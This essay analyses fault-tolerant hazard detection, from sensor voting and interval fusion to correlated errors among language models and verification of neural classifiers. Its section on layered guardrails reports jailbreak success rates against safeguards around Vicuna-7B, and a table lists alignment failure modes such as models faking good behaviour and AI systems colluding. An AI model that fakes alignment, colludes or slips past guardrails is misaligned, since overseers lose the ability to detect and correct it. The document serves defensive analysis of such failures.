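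*Multiscale Visibility Theory* (Akinci, 2026) applies the same idea to signal processing. It tests whether a set of measurements preserves a signal the user has specified in advance, and ignores the rest of the space. Tones of a known frequency vary only in strength and phase, so they fill a two-dimensional subspace however long the recording is. In a simulation with a weak 260 Hz tone, four measurements still preserved the tone fully after two were lost. This matches the count for two-sided detectors of two dimensions plus two losses.

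A preserved signal may still be indistinguishable from noise, and Akinci treats preservation and detectability separately. In the same test, two measurement channels at 258 and 262 Hz each fell short of the required statistical separation of about 8.6, but together they reached 10.5. They count as one detector because the detection needs both channels.

His measure of visibility also shows how closely hazards must match the definition. It is the share of a signal's squared length that lies in the part of the space the measurements can reach. In the example with 40 detectors, a hazard partly outside the 10-dimensional subspace gives weaker readings. The guarantee holds only if at least 90% of the hazard's squared length lies inside the subspace, because 0.316 × √0.9 is 0.3. A hazard entirely outside it reads zero on all 40 detectors, even if none has failed.

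The proof would still be correct, since that hazard was never in the hazard set. Whether the system protects anyone depends mostly on how well the ten dimensions capture real harm. We can't learn that from the theorem or the number of detectors. For text, someone has to decide what counts as harmful before anyone can choose the dimensions.

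## What the proof assumes about how a sensor fails

The coverage theorem assumes that a failed detector raises no alarms and that one alarm is enough. Real detectors can also raise constant false alarms or give slightly wrong readings. To keep the system usable despite such failures, an engineer has to change the alarm rule, and two detectors per hazard may then be too few.

### Silence, false alarms and drift

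A detector that has silently stopped flagging anything gives the same output as a working detector on an empty road, so nobody notices the failure unless the software separately checks that the sensor still delivers data. Text filters can fail in the same way. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users describe replies that arrived with an empty filter result, which one user took to mean that no filtering had happened.

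People quickly notice a detector stuck on alarm, because it flags everything. A filter that is merely too strict also draws complaints. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a question on Microsoft's support site, a customer reports that the filter blocks harmless phrases, more often in French than in English, and calls the application unusable. This is only one customer's account, but a filter that had stopped flagging anything would not have drawn this kind of complaint, because it would have blocked no messages.

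In a partial loss, a detector flags only part of its region, for example because mud covers half a lens. This can be harder to notice than a complete loss, because the detector may still pass a test with an easy hazard. The theorem covers partial loss, since a detector that flags part of its region misses no more hazards than one that flags nothing.

A sensor drifts when its readings gradually move away from the true values. Drift that lowers a classifier's scores shrinks the detection region, as partial loss does, while drift that raises them makes false alarms more common. Either change can happen too slowly for anyone to notice.

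A sensor that fails arbitrarily may produce any output, including a false alarm one moment and a false all-clear the next. A proof that allows for arbitrary failure therefore covers every other type of failure, so the engineer does not have to predict how a sensor will break.

Software that detects sensor faults helps only in part. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) trains a network to recognise faulty input from a camera and other sensors. More than 99% of the network's fault warnings were correct, but it missed 13.9% of camera faults and 15.9% of faults in the other sensors. Warnings from such software are worth acting on, but a sensor may still be faulty when there is no warning.

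### How many detectors must flag each hazard

Let *k* be the number of detectors that must flag an input before the system raises an alarm, and suppose up to *f* detectors can fail arbitrarily.

When every detector works, *m* of them flag a given hazard. In the worst case, *f* of those *m* fail and report nothing, which leaves *m* − *f* flags. The alarm needs *k* flags, so *m* must be at least *k* + *f*.

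Even when all detectors work, *q* of them may wrongly flag a harmless input. In the worst case, *f* others fail and flag it too. The total, *q* + *f*, must stay below *k*, so *q* can be at most *k* − 1 − *f*. Meeting both conditions is enough, because *f* failures can add or remove at most *f* flags.

With one failure and a one-alarm rule, the first condition requires two detectors per hazard. This double coverage still prevents missed hazards when failures are arbitrary, because a faulty detector can't cancel another detector's alarm. But the second condition would require fewer than zero detectors to flag each harmless input, which is impossible. A single detector stuck on would make the system sound the alarm endlessly, so the theorem describes a usable system only if failed detectors fall silent.

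The table gives the requirements for one failure. The numbers refer to how many detectors flag an input when all of them work.

| How the detector fails | One alarm needed | Two alarms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Hazards at least 2, harmless inputs 0 | Hazards at least 3, harmless inputs at most 1 |
| Stuck on alarm | Impossible | Hazards at least 2, harmless inputs 0 |
| Arbitrary | Impossible | Hazards at least 3, harmless inputs 0 |

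Raising *k* further does not make the detectors' task easier, because for arbitrary failures every hazard must have at least 2*f* + 1 more flags than any harmless input, whatever *k* is. With *k* = 3 and one failure, the system can tolerate a false alarm from one working detector on each harmless input, but four detectors must flag each hazard. A higher *k* may be unavoidable for text, because guardrail classifiers regularly flag harmless prompts.

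If an engineer switches the earlier system of four detectors and six hazards from a one-alarm rule to a two-alarm rule without adding coverage, the system can no longer tolerate a detector failure. Exactly two detectors flag each hazard, so the two-alarm rule works as long as nothing fails. If detector A falls silent, hazards 1, 2 and 3 have only one flag each, and the system misses half the hazards. Under the one-alarm rule, it would miss none. To restore the guarantee, the engineer must have a third detector flag each hazard, which raises the number of "flags" entries in the table from 12 to 18.

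If detector A instead gets stuck on alarm, the system still responds to all six hazards, but a false alarm from any one of the other three detectors is now enough to trigger the system. If each working detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, the two-alarm rule gives a false alarm on about 1.4% of harmless inputs when all four work and about 14% when A is stuck.

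### Combining sensors that report numbers

Many sensors report a measurement, such as a temperature or a distance, which is more informative than a flag. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, represents each measurement as an interval that should contain the true value, and assumes that at most *f* of *n* sensors are wrong. The fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. It must contain the true value, because the true value lies in the interval of every correct sensor, and there are at least *n* − *f* of those.

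Suppose three thermometers report [8, 12], [11, 13] and [10, 12.5], and at most one is wrong. The smallest value that lies in at least two intervals is 10, and the largest is 12.5, so the fused interval is [10, 12.5].

An alarm that must sound whenever the temperature exceeds 12 has to sound here, because if thermometer 1 is the faulty one, the temperature could be 12.4. An alarm based on the average of the three midpoints, about 11.1, would stay off. If the engineer knew that all three thermometers worked, the temperature would have to lie in all three intervals, and so between 11 and 12, and no alarm would be necessary.

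Marzullo discusses the same choice for a pressure relief valve. In his design, the valve should open if any value in the interval exceeds the limit. He accepts that it will sometimes open unnecessarily, because the alternative is a possible explosion. For a catalyst that must not enter the vessel at low pressure, the system should inject it only if every value in the interval is high enough. The engineer has to choose between these rules in the specification, since the fused interval is the same either way.

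The number of sensors needed to tolerate one failure depends on the type of failure. Two are enough if the software can always detect which sensor has failed. If a faulty sensor can report a wrong interval undetected, three sensors keep the fused interval no wider than at least one of the reported intervals. If the faulty interval may also be far too wide, four sensors are needed to keep the fused interval no wider than that of some correct sensor. These extra sensors reduce false alarms. A very wide fused interval still contains the true value, so the relief valve would open when it should, but it would also open when the pressure was normal.

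Measuring a position in space can require more sensors. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) shows that when each sensor reports a three-dimensional box, a system needs seven sensors to tolerate one failure and still guarantee a fused box no larger than one of the originals. For spheres, it needs four. Chew and Marzullo point out that a limit of *f* failures assumes little, because the designer does not need to know how often sensors fail or what wrong values they give. But choosing *f* requires some of that knowledge, and a single cause that disables two sensors makes *f* = 1 wrong.

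Sensors can also fail and recover while the software is reading them. If three thermometers fail in turn, each recovering before the next fails, only one is faulty at any moment, but software that reads them one after another might get a wrong reading from all three. Marzullo therefore assumes a limit on how many different sensors fail during the whole time the software is collecting its readings.

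### Rushby's proof and the problem of sudden jumps

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify two results that Marzullo's paper had not stated explicitly: the fused interval always exists, and it contains the true value. The proof assumes that every working sensor's interval contains the true value and that at most *f* sensors are faulty. PVS can check every step that follows from these assumptions, but it can't check whether a manufacturer has stated a thermometer's margin of error correctly.

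Rushby also describes a weakness of the method: a small change in one reading can make the fused interval jump. Suppose a fourth thermometer joins the three in the example and reports [12.6, 14]. If at most one of the four sensors is faulty, the fused interval runs from the lowest to the highest value supported by at least three of them, which gives [11, 12]. If the fourth reading shifts down by only 0.2, to [12.4, 13.8], it overlaps the intervals of thermometers 2 and 3 between 12.4 and 12.5. The fused interval becomes [11, 12.5], and the alarm set at 12 goes off.

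Rushby warns that such a jump could jolt the machinery if the software uses the fused interval to control it. He prefers an interval devised by Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier, which changes only a little when the readings change a little. To allow for one fault, it runs from the second-largest lower end to the second-smallest upper end. In the example, it is [11, 12.5] before and after the shift.

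The smoother interval can be worse for an alarm. When thermometer 4 reports [12.6, 14], its interval does not overlap thermometer 1's or thermometer 3's. If only one thermometer is wrong, it must be number 4, so the temperature cannot exceed 12. The alarm sounds anyway, because the smoother interval extends to 12.5.

The smoother interval also connects the method with the voting rule, because its upper end exceeds the limit exactly when the upper ends of at least *n* − *f* sensors do. With three thermometers and one possible fault, this is a two-alarm rule. When the temperature is above 12, all three thermometers would flag it if they worked, so the hazard has the required three detectors.

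A sensor that reports its own fault is easier to handle, because the software can drop it and reduce both *n* and *f* by one. If thermometer 2 in the original group of three did this, the other two would give [10, 12], and the alarm could stay off. Because the proof allows only one failure, it would not cover a fault in either of the remaining thermometers.

### How far a sensor can drift unnoticed

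Comparing sensors' readings reveals some faults that the sensors don't report. Any sensor whose interval lies wholly outside Marzullo's fused interval must be wrong, but smaller errors can be impossible to detect.

*A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) calculates how large such an error can be. The paper presents software that chooses a reading from several redundant units in an aircraft or spacecraft, and proves it correct with the Rocq theorem prover. A working unit may differ from the true value by up to a fixed tolerance.

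Suppose the tolerance is 1 degree, one unit reads 13 and all the others read 11. If the true temperature is 12, every unit is within its tolerance. If it is 10, the unit that reads 13 is wrong by 3 degrees. The readings are the same in both cases, so comparing them cannot show which case is true. A unit can therefore drift to three times its tolerance without being detected.

The software identifies every unit that drifts further than that, provided enough units remain. If two units may have unreported faults, the software needs at least five that report good health. With only four, two might read 11 and the other two 20, and the readings would not show which pair was right.

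An alarm that uses the selected reading has to allow for the undetectable drift. If danger begins at 100 degrees and the tolerance is 1 degree, the alarm must sound at 97 rather than 99. Otherwise the alarm might miss some temperatures in the stated detection region.

The selected reading may also be old. To avoid switching units after every brief fault, the software repeats the last good reading until the unit recovers or has been faulty for a set number of cycles. If that number is five, the reading can be up to four cycles old, or up to eight if the software cannot then identify a healthy replacement. AP and colleagues assume that the measured quantity changes little from one cycle to the next. That is reasonable for altitude or air pressure, but not for whether a child is in the road, which can change within a cycle.

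The proof assumes that only a limited number of units develop faults at the same time and that the hardware receiving the readings never fails. It excludes Byzantine faults, in which a component may send conflicting information to different recipients.

### Classifiers that may answer "I don't know"

In *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification*, Baruah, Bate and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that output "I don't know" when their confidence is too low. The system runs these classifiers in a sequence, called a cascade, until it has enough definite answers.

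In this model, a fault is a definite answer that is wrong, such as "clear" when a hazard is present. "I don't know" is not a fault, because the system then runs the next classifier. A broken detector that always outputs "I don't know" therefore only wastes time, whereas one that always outputs "clear" counts as faulty whenever a hazard is present.

To tolerate *F* faults, the cascade accepts an answer when *F* + 1 classifiers agree on it. At most *F* of them can be wrong, so at least one is right, and the answer they share must be correct. The classifiers must be sufficiently unlikely to fail together, which rules out pairs that read the same sensor. If the classifiers disagree, or too few give a definite answer, a final classifier decides, and the model assumes that it never fails. Without it, the system would need 2*F* + 1 definite answers so that the correct ones form a majority.

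Baruah and colleagues applied the method to recordings of vehicles from microphones, a camera and a geophone, which senses ground vibrations. They chose the order of their nine classifiers that gave the shortest average running time when nothing was faulty. With a final classifier that takes 40 seconds, that average was about 0.5 seconds with no fault tolerance, 24 seconds with tolerance for one fault and 39 seconds with tolerance for two.

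The running times the researchers report imply that, when the system is designed to tolerate one fault, the final classifier decides about 57% of inputs even when nothing is faulty. So the guarantee depends largely on a component that is assumed to be perfect. In the case study this component was hypothetical, and the researchers assigned it a running time. They also acknowledge that evidence about which classifiers fail together can't usually support a 100% guarantee.

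The paper suggests that the last step could instead treat the input as a hazard. This doesn't require a perfect classifier, but at the rate in the case study it would raise an alarm for more than half of all inputs.

A cascade for assessing crop damage depends on its last classifier in a similar way. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a first model clears images of healthy crops and passes uncertain ones to a second. When the researchers added sensor noise, the first model sent 96.8% of images to the second, and the share of damaged crops the system caught rose to 99.7%. But the second model always received clean images. The paper warns against expecting the same result when noise reaches both models, as it would if they shared a faulty camera.

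## The assumption that only one sensor fails

Engineers accept the theorem's limit of one failed detector partly because surviving more failures means paying for more detectors for every hazard. They also expect double failures to be extremely rare. Weast considers a car with a camera system and a separate radar-and-lidar system, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. He multiplies the two rates and concludes that both systems fail together only once in 100 million hours. By his estimate, a fleet of 100 cars could verify the 10,000-hour figure in a few months. The same fleet would need more than a century to drive 100 million hours.

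The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent and somebody notices each one quickly.

### A second failure before anyone notices the first

Multiplying hourly probabilities gives the chance that both systems fail within the same hour. This is the right figure only if a failed system is working again, or the car is off the road, within about an hour. Suppose instead that failures go unnoticed until a mechanic checks both systems, every 1,000 hours. Each system then has about a 10% chance of failing between checks, so both fail in about 1% of the intervals. That is one double failure in roughly 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as Weast's estimate, even though the failures are independent.

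The rate of double failures grows in proportion to the time between checks. An automatic test every hour would bring it back to Weast's figure. With a check every 1,000 hours, each system would have to be about 32 times as reliable to reach the same rate. Both calculations assume that the check reveals every fault.

### Common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several detectors fail or miss the same hazard together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

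A power cut that stops two sensors violates the single-failure assumption. If detectors A and B in the four-detector example share a power supply, one blown fuse makes hazard 1 a blind spot. An engineer can adapt the theorem by listing the possible causes of failure and the detectors each one disables. No single cause on the list creates a blind spot if and only if, whichever cause occurs, every hazard still has a working detector that flags it. The same counting argument proves this, but only for the causes on the list.

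Detectors can also miss the same hazard while all of them work as designed. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each detector's misses instead have a shared cause, that cause makes both miss 0.1% of hazards. The other misses, 0.9% of hazards for each detector, coincide by chance for about 0.008% of hazards. Both detectors therefore miss about 0.108% of hazards, roughly eleven times as many as if their misses were independent.

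Adding a third detector with the same weakness barely helps. If the detectors failed independently, all three would miss only 0.0001% of hazards, but the shared weakness keeps the figure at 0.1%, a thousand times as high.

The theorem requires double coverage, which with three detectors means that no two of them ever miss the same hazard. Even detectors that miss hazards independently would not meet this requirement, because if each misses 1% of hazards, about 0.03% of hazards are caught by fewer than two detectors.

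Detectors that share no parts may still miss the same hazards, because some hazards are harder to detect than others. Suppose each of two detectors misses 0.1% of easy hazards and 9.1% of hard ones, and a tenth of all hazards are hard. Each detector then misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 0.083% of all hazards get past both detectors, roughly eight times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Almost all of the hazards that both miss are hard ones.

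### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

Redundancy worked in hardware before programmers adopted it. Physical parts that wear out tend to fail independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults in software do not necessarily do the same. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method depends on the programmers making different mistakes.

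In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. Much like a safety classifier, each program had to decide whether simulated radar reflections came from a threat that called for an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

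Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. But more than one program failed in 1,255 tests. Had the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed in 323 tests, and a program from California failed in all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

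The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and programs from both universities shared failures, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Four programmers separately assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

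The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that extra versions are useless. The method has recently attracted new interest because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports, language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. The extra versions improve reliability less if the models make the same mistakes.

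### Correlated errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the 349-model leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

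This result is less relevant to safety classifiers than it may seem, because a classifier can miss a hazard only by not flagging it, so two classifiers that miss the same hazard always give the same wrong answer. An argument that the classifiers have no blind spots depends on how often they miss the same hazards.

The similarity measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed is closer to what we need. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For yes-or-no decisions without probabilities, it reduces to:

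κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two classifiers are each right on 90% of inputs and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of inputs, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, Cohen's κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of inputs rather than 1%.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. But the data came from multiple-choice tests, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for hazard detection.

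Voting among models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been wrong on half the questions, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%.

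*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three well-known models on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes most sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters face surprises too, but the paper says the correlation between their errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

### Attackers and layers of guardrails

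Miss rates describe a random sample of hazards, but an attacker can keep trying until a prompt gets through. If two detectors together miss 0.01% of harmful prompts, an attacker who sends 1,000 random ones has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past both. If they miss 0.108%, the chance is about 66%. Attackers who learn from each attempt can succeed much more often.

The theorem still holds however long the attacker searches, but the attacker benefits from mistakes in its premises, including gaps too small to appear in ordinary tests.

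Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model from 2023. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used an automated attack to look for wordings that got past each safeguard. With no safeguard, 74% of the attempts succeeded. A guardrail classifier cut the success rate to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference, and the sixth cut the rate only to 65%. A second attack, which used far fewer resources, got past the guardrail classifier 19% of the time.

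The seven safeguards offer little more protection against the first attack than a single detector would. If the guardrail classifier went offline, the other six might block few of the attack's prompts, although together they could block more than any one of them alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured whether the same requests succeeded against different safeguards. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guardrail classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so the overlap does not show that the safeguards share a weakness. Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, because the average correlation for these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 when they controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model.

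These correlations do not give the rate of joint misses, because the attack produced different prompts for each safeguard. For two detectors that receive the same inputs and have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 1% of the time, the chance that both miss is 0.01% when ρ is 0, about 0.109% when ρ is 0.1, and about 0.6% when ρ is 0.6.

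When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations of safeguards directly, more attempts succeeded than they had predicted from testing each safeguard separately. This held in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The combination also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

### Do AI safety techniques share failure modes?

Developers also combine techniques for making the AI system itself safe, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% when they always fail together.

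Their paper, from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), examines seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
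- Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Iterated amplification builds up a model's abilities from tasks that a person has broken into easier parts.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

The table shows which techniques Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to each of seven failure modes.

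| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| The model generalises dangerously from its safety training | All except Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Training on a narrow harmful task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
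| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. Combining these techniques may therefore give little extra protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two.

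Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They leave three combinations of technique and failure mode undecided. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. When two techniques share an entry in the table, both could fail under the same condition, but the table doesn't give the probability that they would.

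### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the risk for a driverless freight train that detects obstacles with cameras. The train has three detection modules, each with two channels that use separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train continues only if all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it, apart from faults in the voting equipment, which contribute little to the risk.

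The researchers assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Two independent channels then miss 0.16%, and three independent modules miss about 4 in a billion. With two obstacles or spells of poor visibility a day, this gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, well below the tolerable limit of 10⁻⁷. (The paper's figure for a single module, 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, does not follow from these inputs, which give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This does not affect the final result.)

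Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the channels are independent because they have separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. They acknowledge that fog, snow or a sandstorm can affect both cameras in a module, but expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and trigger an emergency stop. To check that the two image-processing methods are independent, they propose a statistical test of whether the channels rely on the same pixels, but they report no results from such a test.

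Even a successful test would not establish independence. One channel might use an obstacle's outline and the other its surface, yet both might miss a dark obstacle at dusk. The test also compares only the two channels within a module, while the calculation requires independence across all three modules.

The result is extremely sensitive to this assumption. At two obstacles a day, the train would reach the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour if all six channels missed the same 1.2 or so obstacles in a million. A cause common to all six would be enough to reach that limit if it accounted for just one in 33,000 of each channel's misses. If it accounted for a tenth of them, the train would miss an obstacle about once every 3,000 hours, roughly a million times the calculated rate.

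### What deliberate diversity can achieve

Designers can reply that they can build in diversity deliberately. Darkness affects a camera but not a radar, so Weast's two systems should share fewer misses than two cameras would. Developers can also train classifiers on different data or give them different architectures. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for common failure modes and design them out. They suggest that software may need equivalent methods.

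Redundancy can also be worthwhile when some misses have a shared cause. In the example where a tenth of them do, a second detector cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.108%, a ninefold improvement. If the detectors' misses were independent, the improvement would be a hundredfold.

Buying models from different suppliers may not add much diversity. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

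To show that diversity reduces shared misses, researchers would have to run both detectors on the same representative hazards and count how many get past both. With 10,000 hazards and a 1% miss rate for each detector, they should expect about one joint miss if the detectors are independent and about eleven if a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause. Separate counts for fog, darkness or less common languages would show where the joint misses cluster. For text classifiers, researchers should also attack the complete system. To find shared breakdowns, engineers can cut a power supply or corrupt a prompt and see which detectors stop working.

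Such tests cannot establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. For the freight train, showing with 95% confidence that all six channels together miss fewer than 1.2 obstacles in a million would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss. At two encounters a day, a single train would need about 3,400 years. Test images could replace most of the encounters, but the result would depend on how well the images represent obstacles on real tracks.

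## Proving that a classifier flags every input in a region

Establishing a very low miss rate from sampled hazards can take centuries. A verifier works without samples by calculating a lower bound, a number that the classifier's score never falls below anywhere in the stated region. If this bound is above the threshold, the classifier flags every input in the region.

For the toy classifier with the score 2*a* + *b*, checking one corner of the region was enough. Kezins and colleagues used the same shortcut when they verified only the final layer of their guardrail classifiers. A complete neural network is harder to verify because its lowest score may occur anywhere in the region.

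### Intervals, straight lines and case splits

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Consider a tiny network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, *p* and *q*:

*p* = max(0, 2*x*), *q* = max(0, *x*), score = *p* − *q* + 0.2

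The network flags scores above 0. When *x* is negative, both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.2. When *x* is positive, the score is *x* + 0.2. The lowest score is 0.2, so the network flags every input. We can work this out from the formulas, but a verification method must also work for networks with thousands of neurons.

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Here *p* lies between 0 and 2 and *q* between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. This bound is valid but too loose to certify the region, because it combines *p* = 0 with *q* = 1, although any *x* that makes *q* equal 1 makes *p* equal 2. Interval bounds are very fast to compute, but they don't account for neurons sharing the same inputs, and the resulting errors accumulate in deep networks.

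Linear relaxation accounts for the shared input by bounding each neuron's output with a straight line above or below it. In the example, *q* never rises above (*x* + 1)/2, and *p* never falls below 0.5*x*. The score is therefore at least 0.5*x* − (*x* + 1)/2 + 0.2, which is −0.3 for every *x*. Using the flat line *p* ≥ 0 instead would give −0.8 again. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to raise the bound, but no choice of lines gives more than −0.3 here, so linear relaxation still can't certify this network.

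A complete solver can determine whether a classifier flags every input in a region. One common type uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. If it splits the example at *x* = 0, both neurons become linear in each half, and the bound is exactly 0.2 in both. Other complete solvers write the network as equations, with an on-off variable for each ReLU, and search for a solution that violates the specification.

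These solvers sacrifice speed. If 50 neurons can each be on either side of their bend, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good bounds let the solver rule out most of them at once, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially. The time also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems whose designers rewrote networks so that more neurons could be on either side, which made the proofs harder without changing the networks' outputs.

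### What verifiers can handle now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 sets of problems (Ladner and colleagues), up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The largest network had 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training), but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify, so one set of image problems used small ones with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The competition's text classifiers had about 4,000 parameters. Their input was 30 numbers that a separate language model had produced from a sentence, and the proofs did not cover that model. Kezins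 and colleagues' largest guardrail classifier used a model with 8 billion parameters.

The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. In one set of problems, the networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions have only five inputs and 300 neurons, so a region can describe a whole class of encounters. Image problems usually cover only slight changes to one picture. In a set about camera movement, a typical region covers shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre. A certificate for such a region is little evidence of how the network handles pedestrians in general.

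Ladner and colleagues also include results for six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. One network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

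Some of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy arises because the verifier runs out of time. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 14.3% of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. An engineer proving that a classifier has no blind spots has to leave these unresolved inputs out of the detection region, even though the classifier may well flag them.

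### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate when a network is too large for these methods. It replaces the classifier with a modified one, which makes many copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy and runs the original classifier on all of them. The modified classifier flags the input if the original flags more than half of the copies. This uses only the original classifier's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design.

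Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier flags 99% of the noisy copies of some hazard. If the hazard changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so the share flagged can't drop suddenly. In the worst case, the missed 1% all lie in the direction of the change, but the share still stays above half until the hazard has moved 2.33σ. The modified classifier therefore flags every input within that distance of the original hazard.

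More noise gives a larger certified distance but hides details the classifier needs. The certificate applies only to the modified classifier, so if an engineer certifies that version but installs the original because it runs faster, the installed program has no certificate.

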